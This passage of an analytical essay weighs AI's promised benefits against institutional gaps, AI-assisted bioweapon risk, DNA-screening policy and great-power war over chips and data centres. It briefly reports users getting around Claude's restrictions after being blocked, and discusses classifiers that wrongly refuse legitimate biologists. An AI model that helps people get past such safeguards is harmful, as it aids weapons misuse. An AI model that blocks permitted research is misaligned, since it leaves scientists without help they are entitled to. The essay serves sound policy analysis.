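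*The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published on OpenAI's website, makes a related criticism of the whole industry. The lecturer, who speaks only for himself, says that San Francisco has plenty of positive visions of future technology but lacks a positive vision of "our institutional future: how is this all going to work?"

### Hassabis and the end of scarcity

Hassabis told Wired in June 2025 that if everything goes well, AGI should bring an era of "radical abundance", with cures for terrible diseases, longer lives and new sources of energy, and that this could begin around 2030. In April he had told 60 Minutes that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. He also worries about people and hostile states using AI to do harm.

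In a Guardian interview in the summer of 2025, Hassabis said that society would have to distribute the new wealth fairly, and that this was more of a political question. A scientist can reasonably leave the design of a tax system to politicians, but whether a poor family receives the cures he forecasts depends on what they decide.

He also hopes that abundance will make politics easier, because people need not fight over what exists if everyone can have more. He gives the example of water. Desalination already works but uses a lot of energy, so cheap fusion power could end many shortages. This is a better argument than Altman's about chips, since a country with enough water gains nothing by taking its neighbour's. But the plants and pipelines have to survive until fusion power arrives, and an army can cut off a city's water whatever the price of energy. Many wars are also about territory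 or rank, which fusion power does not increase.

Hassabis had suggested international collaboration on the most advanced research, so Altman called the joint laboratory in his October talk the "Demis" plan. According to Correio do Estado, such an organisation could make its models available to the countries that take part. That would settle part of the distribution question in advance, but only for countries that join and whose governments can use what they receive.

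### Andreessen's reliance on law and strength

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen trusts existing institutions. He cites criminal laws against misuse and counts on legislators to ban new harmful uses as they appear. He also wants governments to use AI for defence, for example to protect computer networks and catch terrorists. He expects AI to reduce deaths in war, because commanders and politicians with AI advisers would make fewer mistakes under pressure. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI and spread its use of the technology for political control, so he argues that American companies should build as fast as they can.

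| Andreessen's premise | What has to work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is already a crime | Police who can find and arrest the offender, and courts that convict | The offender lives abroad, is ready to die or has taken over the courts |
| Legislators can ban new kinds of misuse | A parliament that acts before the harm spreads | The first use kills thousands of people |
| AI strengthens defence | Agencies with the staff and money to use it | Countries whose governments can't pay for either |
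| AI advisers make war less deadly | Leaders on both sides who want fewer deaths | A leader who wants to kill civilians |
| American speed prevents Chinese dominance | Deterrence, so that the losing side accepts its position | A rival who attacks before it falls too far behind |

The first premise is stronger than it looks. Criminal law also applies before any harm occurs. Many countries make it a crime to plan an attack or to possess a pathogen as a weapon, so police can arrest someone who has not yet hurt anyone, but only if they know about him. AI could make such people harder to detect, because someone who once needed several trained accomplices, any of whom might have talked, may now need only a computer.

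Punishment also works better for some crimes than for others. A court can make a thief return money, and the threat of prison deters many people. Neither helps much with an epidemic that has already crossed borders, or with an attacker who expects to die in it.

Andreessen's fear of China also undermines his reliance on law. He relies on strength against China because no court can make a great power obey, and the same is true of any government that misuses AI, including his own. His answer to misuse therefore covers private criminals, but preventing war and coups depends on deterrence and on officials who refuse illegal orders.

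### Does defence win by itself?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but not his confidence that defence will keep up. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive" and acc for "acceleration". He argues that some technologies favour attackers and others defenders, and that people live more freely where defence is easier, as in mountainous Switzerland, one of his examples. Because companies develop whatever is profitable, which may not be what protects people, he concludes that society has to choose defensive technologies deliberately and build them early. They include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software that programmers can prove correct and tools for checking disputed claims.

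This matters for Andreessen's forecast because he treats AI as equally available to both sides. Even if police and terrorists have the same model, a terrorist needs to succeed only once, while the police need money, equipment and permission before they can act on the model's output.

In a second essay, published in January 2025, Buterin considers what to do if very powerful AI arrives before the defences are ready. He suggests making users, sellers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that is not enough, he would have governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Liability needs courts, and the cut would need agreement among the major powers, so d/acc depends on working institutions too. His defensive technologies depend on them less, since clean air in a building, for example, protects the people inside even when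 the health ministry has stopped working.

The best reply to Buterin is that people who fear an attack will pay for protection, so the market does not neglect defence. Software security is the strongest example of this. The lecture on OpenAI's website describes an urgent effort in October 2026 to fix serious flaws that AI systems had found in the core infrastructure of the internet. Software makers have good reason to fund such work, and one fix can protect millions of computers.

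The reply is weaker for disease. Anyone who pays for clean air in a school or for an early-warning laboratory also protects people who paid nothing, so private buyers will spend less than the protection is worth to everyone. Governments or charities have to make up the difference. Even for software, the lecturer describes the work as a race to use a capability for good before malicious actors use it for harm, and he expects more such races soon. This looks more like the deliberate effort Buterin asks for than something markets do unprompted. Altman also concedes much of Buterin's point when he asks for a society-wide defence against pathogens.

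### What governments had taken on by December 2026

Altman, Hassabis and Andreessen all leave some of the work of dealing with AI's dangers to governments, which had accepted only part of it by the end of 2026. The most important binding rules covered a few kinds of misuse.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and fines for breaking them since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft |
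| United States, federal | Ordinary criminal law, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 | Hacking and bioweapons are crimes with or without AI, and websites must remove intimate images, real or AI-made, that somebody posted without consent |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow their own plans and report critical safety incidents to the state |
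| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intention of inciting people to commit crimes or harm themselves or others |

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, since the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law makes developers disclose their precautions but lets them choose most of those precautions. Neither law regulates how a government uses AI in a war or would stop an army from using it in a coup.

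In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for federal officials to examine the most advanced AI models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord fits on one page and that the president called the approach "self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

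The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems. Each company will have an internal team that checks these controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

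These are sensible controls, and several would be useful in a statute. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and it doesn't cover companies that did not sign. It also leaves some safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to other rules. A voluntary commitment can still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court might then compare a careless developer's conduct with what its competitors had promised, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm.

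On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the group used its first meeting to ask the president's scientific advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. California already requires reports of some such incidents.

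The members of the force have 120 days to report, with the deadline falling in February 2027, and their mandate covers the harm that too much regulation might do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. In December 2026, Altman was asking society to decide how far AI should go while the federal government was relying on companies like his to regulate themselves.

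New rules would not be enough for some dangers, because the people most able to cause them work for the governments that would have to prevent them. A government can regulate a laboratory that sells a dangerous model, but governments themselves start wars, and soldiers or officials usually carry out coups.

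## Bioweapon misuse and the promise of medical progress

A biological attack is the hardest of the four dangers to separate from the promised benefits, because the skill that speeds up cures can also help an attacker. Someone who knows how a virus enters human cells can use that knowledge to block the virus or to make it more dangerous. It is therefore hard for an AI company to build a model that is very good at medicine but can't help someone make a weapon.

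Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models of DNA to design complete working genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this kind may one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the host of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, calls the experiment a warning sign. Her guest, the biologist Steph Guerra, hopes that AI tools for biology will lead to cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, mentions a similar problem in drug discovery, where a program produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when its users reversed its goal. The article adds that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

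The purpose of a request is often hard to judge from its wording. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, describes one of them, a plan to help a dangerous bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics and develop vaccines. Anthropic was suspicious partly because some users found ways around the model's restrictions after it had blocked them.

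### Motive and ability

The fullest argument that AI could lead to a bioweapon attack is in Amodei's January 2026 essay. He starts from the idea that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in biology, a disciplined personality and a career to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill and patience.

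There have been exceptions. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995. The cult also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed, although the man in charge of the work had trained in virology.

Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer. More people would then be capable of an attack, and the newcomers would be more likely to have a motive. Evidence that many terrorists are well educated seems to contradict him. He replies that if an attack requires great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, no matter who else would like to attack. This explanation is sound, but it leaves open how many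 unskilled people would attack if they could.

The risk depends heavily on how likely each capable person is to attack, which is unknown. Suppose AI makes a million people capable of a major attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of carrying one out in a given year. The chance of at least one attack within five years is then about 40 percent. If each person's yearly chance is instead one in a billion, the five-year chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

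Amodei concedes that people who are able to carry out a biological attack may rarely want to, and calls this the best objection to his argument. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent men. It might also take more patience than most of them have. But he considers this "very flimsy protection", because ideological terrorists can be very patient and one success would be enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one over several years.

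He notes in a footnote that serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. Murderers apparently copied one another. This suggests that people won't automatically want to use a new ability, but also that a single well-known biological attack could inspire more.

He also argues that biology favours the attacker. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and organise millions of people to take it. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, one infection becomes about a million in 100 days, whereas even the COVID vaccines took about nine months.

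Much more capable AI could make worse attacks possible. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Mirror molecules have medical uses, since drugs made from them might last longer in the body. But existing organisms might be unable to break down a mirror bacterium, which could then spread without limit. The scientists thought somebody could plausibly create one within one to a few decades, and Amodei worries that AI might shorten that time. He grants that the feasibility and effects of mirror life are very uncertain.

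### The laboratory trial

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. The best public evidence on it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

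The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

AI did not help more people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

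After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, because they chose it after seeing some of the results.

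The main result is also less reassuring than it looks. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. They had expected far more participants to succeed, as had the specialists and professional forecasters they surveyed, who predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

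### Why other results look more alarming

Amodei reports a larger effect. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that AI might already make a person two or three times as likely to succeed in some of the relevant areas. The trial can't rule out a doubling, but its estimate makes a tripling unlikely for a typical laboratory task. The two findings may not conflict, since Amodei doesn't specify in the essay which tasks Anthropic measured or who attempted them.

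Computer-based tests show the largest effects. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI can do, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers, worked with university researchers to test novices on biology questions with or without AI. Those with AI outscored trained experts on several tests. *Novice Uplift?*, in the newsletter thinkingaides, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to only 17 percent with AI, and that the study involved no laboratory work.

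Laboratory work needs practical skills that are hard to convey in writing. Both groups in the Massachusetts trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. But missing skills are only part of the explanation, because the models also made mistakes that an expert might have noticed. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave incorrect advice, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports.

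The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker would gain. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials in secret and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and practise more with the models. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones are much better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

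The trial also included no trained biologists. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London quoted by Digi24, says that AI amplifies the expertise people already have. Some experts therefore consider organisations with their own laboratories the more immediate danger. Documented cases of misuse are much less advanced. In India, police investigated a doctor and others on suspicion of using chatbots to learn how to make the poison ricin, though it isn't clear that the answers helped them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a bioweapon project by itself.

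AI companies have taken precautions without proof that their models can help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic has released its most capable models since Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. OpenAI uses a similar threshold, which is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In 2025 it began treating its leading models as if they had crossed that threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that they had. These decisions show that the companies can't rule out the risk, which is a good reason for precautions, but they don't measure how much the models would help someone make a weapon.

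In June, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the dangers AI had already created for computer security. In the same essay, he proposed compulsory tests that would cover how useful a model is for making biological weapons.

### What an attack could cost

Amodei fears casualties in the millions, and COVID-19, whatever its origin, gives a sense of that scale. The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. It also estimated that global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, to its 2012 level. In early 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world would lose nearly $14 trillion in economic output by the end of 2024.

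A loss on this scale would be terrible, but it would not by itself outweigh the benefits Amodei promises. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. A cure that reached every patient would save as many lives in about 18 months as COVID-19 took in its first two years.

But a pandemic would also make it harder to develop and deliver the cure. In 2020 many clinical trials stopped recruiting patients, and in 2021 about 25 million children missed routine vaccinations. An attacker might also choose something deadlier than COVID-19, or attack more than once. COVID-19 did also speed up medicine by bringing mRNA vaccines into general use years earlier than most people had expected. Whether a similar effort would follow an attack depends on how many scientists, factories and health workers could still work.

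### When safeguards block the wrong people

Safeguards impose a smaller loss, but they impose it every day, even if no one attacks. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and it runs a separate program called a classifier that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Amodei writes that for some models, the classifiers account for almost 5 percent of the cost of answering users. He worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them.

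Classifiers also block legitimate researchers, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose 100,000 biologists and ten would-be attackers use a model. A classifier that stops 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly stops 1 percent of the biologists will block about ten attackers and 1,000 biologists. If those biologists work on dangerous viruses, they may be developing vaccines that everyone else needs.

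There is little public evidence of how often this happens. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a trial version of its classifier raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase is small, but it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. The rate for virologists could be much higher. In the study by Scale AI and its partners, however, about 90 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Such easy access is useful to students, but it is also a security risk.

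One solution is to place fewer restrictions on verified researchers. Google DeepMind will look into giving researchers trusted access to its best models as part of its work with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. This should help scientists at well-known institutions. It will be less useful to a doctor in a poor country whose university has no agreement with an AI company, although Amodei expects many of the benefits to reach such countries.

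### Screening orders for DNA

Controls on materials can stop some attackers whom a classifier misses. Researchers routinely order custom synthetic DNA from companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company screening an order compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening hinders legitimate research less than a ban would, because a researcher with an unusual order can explain what it is for.

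Voluntary screening of DNA orders has worked badly. Amodei cites a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people. Turning the DNA into a virus requires the kind of laboratory skill that most novices in the Massachusetts trial lacked, but screening becomes more important if AI starts to supply that skill.

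In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that executives of companies that make DNA also signed it. These companies have a commercial reason to support a rule that applies to everyone, because otherwise those that screen must compete with those that save money by not screening.

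The American government already had a set of rules for researchers with federal funding. But a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page on a government website. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes what it requires:

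- Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and report suspicious ones.
- New DNA-making machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised.
- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

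The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover people without federal funding, which a bioterrorist is unlikely to have. Some suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them and apply the rules to every supplier in the American market.

王 (2026) relays other concerns in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks determined buyers could exploit the 50-nucleotide limit. He also expects a lot of extra work for the people who oversee biological safety at research institutions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many DNA-making machines already in use. The government agency that must set the standards and test the screening programs is not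 guaranteed enough money to do so.

Screening in other countries also matters because buyers can order DNA from abroad. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has proposed a biotechnology law that includes screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep American customers. This would work best if the rules covered the whole market, but current American policy gives foreign companies a reason to screen only if they want to sell to researchers with federal funding.

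### Reactions against biology

Fear of biology can also slow medical progress. In July 2026 the Trump administration stopped federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also ends support for certain research abroad. The policy appeared while American politicians were still arguing about whether COVID-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

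The policy may well prevent an accident. But some of the research that fits its definition also shows which animal viruses are close to infecting people, and therefore which vaccines to prepare. How much of this research the policy will restrict depends on how broadly officials interpret the definition, and it's too early to tell.

With few exceptions, the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work such as AI research, even if somebody uses it to design new biological agents. The restrictions apply when a project includes plans to make those agents. This leaves the part of biology that AI speeds up most largely unrestricted, while the experiments that AI still depends on face more obstacles.

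All of this happened without proof that a laboratory caused the pandemic. After a confirmed AI-assisted attack, politicians would probably go much further, and they would have little time to distinguish dangerous from useful research. They might close laboratories, restrict AI models for biology or stop the sale of DNA to small companies. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, so a three-year ban would take up a large part of that period. An attack could also make people more suspicious of new vaccines, especially if they learned that similar technology had produced the disease.

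### Could defence catch up?

AI could also strengthen the defence, and this is the best reason to think the balance might change. Vitalik Buterin's case for building defensive technologies early is based on this hope. Amodei supports such work but thinks we should limit our expectations until the technology improves. Each of the main defences depends partly on governments.

| Defence | What it could do | What it needs from governments |
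|---|---|---|
| Fast vaccines | Protect people against a particular agent once scientists have identified it | Regulators who can decide quickly, factories on standby and a way to reach every district |
| Early detection | Start the response while few people are infected | Permanent funding for testing, and officials who report bad news |
| Air cleaning | Reduce the spread of airborne diseases, including unknown ones | Building standards and money for schools, hospitals and public transport |
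| Protective equipment | Keep nurses and other essential workers at their jobs | Stockpiles, or a promise to pay suppliers an agreed price in an emergency |

AI can probably help most with designing vaccines and recognising new pathogens. *Wired* reported on Radical Numerics, a company whose model can supposedly identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. Faster approval would also help, and Amodei mentions biodefence as one reason to reform the agencies that approve medicines. But AI helps much less with building factories or persuading frightened families to accept vaccination.

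Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow quickly. If cases double every five days, a country that notices the disease 30 days sooner faces one sixty-fourth as many cases. But the country gains nothing if officials hide the outbreak or nobody has the authority to act. Air cleaning avoids this problem because it works before anyone knows there is an attack, but it has to be in place beforehand and doesn't stop diseases that spread through water or food.

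Governments have started to pay for some of this. Britain is putting £100 million into its AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab is supposed to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and keep AI from helping anyone make a weapon. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. The argument for such spending is strong because it would also help against natural epidemics, so it would be useful even if Amodei is wrong about attackers.

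Countries with weak governments would benefit least from medical progress, because they would struggle to deliver even vaccines designed elsewhere. A pathogen released anywhere could reach them within weeks, and they would probably wait longest for protection, as many poor countries did during COVID-19.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. A lack of information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually get both, so other countries have to deter it. They can do this only if they can identify the attacker, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, warns that AI might help attackers design agents that investigators can't trace.

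Amodei is usually sceptical of international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for biological weapons, since treaties already ban them and "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." This gives rival governments a reason to work together against terrorists, but a government that is losing a war might still use a biological weapon of its own.

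## Great-power war and the supply of AI

A great-power war would reduce the benefits of AI even if nobody used a biological weapon. It could destroy the chips, power stations and data centres that AI needs. Governments would probably use much of the surviving computing power for military purposes, and would close their borders to goods, data and scientists. Amodei hopes that democracies can stay safe by building powerful AI first and sharing its benefits with countries that support them. Some critics think this plan could start such a war, and others think it would end in a different disaster.

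### Chips from one island

Most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). That figure covers the whole company, including its factories outside Taiwan.

The market research firm TrendForce counts by location instead. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, by van Gerven, reports TrendForce's estimate that Taiwan has 68 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips, and 80 percent for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the finest chips require. TrendForce expected the 68 percent to fall to 60 percent in 2027 as other countries built factories. Meanwhile, the AI boom has made TSMC even more dominant. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC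 rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC's share of the market for made-to-order chips rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, when it sold nearly ten times as much as Samsung, its closest competitor.

An attacker could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could cut off the factories' electricity, as well as the machines, chemicals and spare parts they need from abroad. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output, and that a blockade alone would cost about half as much. Spending on AI chips has risen steeply since then, so the loss might now be larger.

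AI would keep running after chip shipments stopped, because chips already in data centres last for years. Computing power would stop growing, though. If it normally doubles every year, a two-year halt in production would leave the world with a quarter of the computing power it had expected. Existing models could go on reading scans and advising doctors, but cures that depend on much better models, or on many more copies of them, would come later.

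Many people in Taiwan hope that the world's dependence on their chips will protect them, an idea usually called the "silicon shield" (DW). If the shield works, building factories elsewhere would reduce the damage from a war but might also make one more likely. American export controls could also raise the risk of war, since China has less reason to spare factories whose best chips it can't buy. It's hard to say how much either effect matters, because Chinese leaders have other reasons both to want Taiwan and to avoid a war with the United States.

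### Data centres within range

Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones against data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as confirming that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain.

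Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can keep running when one fails. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article also cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of such size. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the strikes disrupted banking and payments.

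A regional power did this with drones, and China or the United States could hit many more sites at much greater distances. The damage in March was local, though, and companies with copies of their systems on another continent could switch to those. A clinic that relies on an AI adviser in a distant data centre may have no such backup, and would then lose the adviser if the data centre or the cable failed. A smaller model on the clinic's own computer would keep working as long as there was electricity.

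### The military's share of 100 million geniuses

Amodei's essay of June 2026 illustrates how much AI a government might divert to military use. He imagines a "virtual country of 100 million geniuses", each a copy of a powerful AI. Ten million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and 10 million on intelligence. Another 10 million could advance science in general, and for the remaining 50 million he writes only "and so on". He uses the example to show how powerful such a country would be, not to predict that any government will divide its AI this way.

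Amodei's illustration assigns 40 million of its 50 million allocated copies to military and intelligence work, which is at least 40 percent of the total. That share looks like the military effort of a country mobilised for total war. The United States spent roughly 40 percent of its economic output on defence at the height of the Second World War and spends about 3 percent today.

In a real war, the armed forces would probably get first choice of the remaining computing power. Suppose air strikes and a chip shortage reduce the 100 million copies to 50 million, and the military keeps its 40 million. That leaves 10 million for civilian use, down from 60 million, so halving the total cuts civilian use by five-sixths. If the number used for science falls in proportion, it drops from 10 million to about 1.7 million.

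How long this would delay a cure depends on what limits research. Ten years of expected progress would take 60 years if the pace of discovery rose in proportion to the number of copies, but about 25 if it rose only with the square root. Both rules are simplifications, but Amodei's view that experiments soon become the bottleneck favours the second.

Computers can also switch tasks faster than factories can. American carmakers needed months to switch to tanks and aircraft in 1942, but a data centre could switch from designing drugs to designing weapons in an afternoon, and back just as quickly after the war. Some military research would also help civilians, such as work on treating wounds or protecting hospital computers from hackers.

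### Closed borders

Medical research relies on countries sharing what they know. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. If China and the United States were at war, neither government would probably let its scientists share such data freely, and the other side might not trust it. Even a war between other countries can interrupt research. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

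Drug trials suffer too, because a single country may not have enough patients to test a drug for a rare disease. In the June essay, Amodei suggests that allied countries align their rules for approving medicines, which could speed up both testing and approval. But the suggestion covers only allies. If the world split into two hostile blocs, each might have to repeat the other's trials of a drug or do without it.

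Trade in ordinary medicines is also vulnerable. India supplies much of the world with cheap generic drugs, but its manufacturers buy most of their active ingredients from China. A blockade or a trade ban could leave an African clinic without even drugs whose patents expired decades ago. In a divided world, the medicines with the most secure supply are those that many countries can make from common ingredients, and AI could help by finding simpler ways to produce them.

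### When war speeds up research

War can also speed up medical progress. The best-studied case is the United States in the Second World War, where the Office of Scientific Research and Development organised much of the work. It signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $7.5 billion in 2020 prices, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Sampat and Gross, 2021). Sampat's *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* describes wartime programmes on penicillin, antimalarial drugs, vaccines, blood substitutes and hormones.

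Gross and Sampat (2022) conclude in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that this research helped to win the war and then transformed civilian life, with effects that lasted for decades. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) found that the agency's money created clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with more new companies and jobs until at least the 1970s. The money also permanently shifted American invention towards the kinds of technology the agency had funded.

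This is strong evidence against the idea that war only destroys, but the Americans had advantages that might be missing in a war over AI. Most importantly, no enemy could bomb their laboratories. British scientists had discovered penicillin and shown that it cured infections, but British companies were too busy with the war to produce much of it. Two of the scientists took it to the United States in 1941, and three years later American factories were making enough for the invasion of France. Today, China and the United States can hit each other's data centres with missiles, and most of the best chips are made in Taiwan, where the war would probably be fought.

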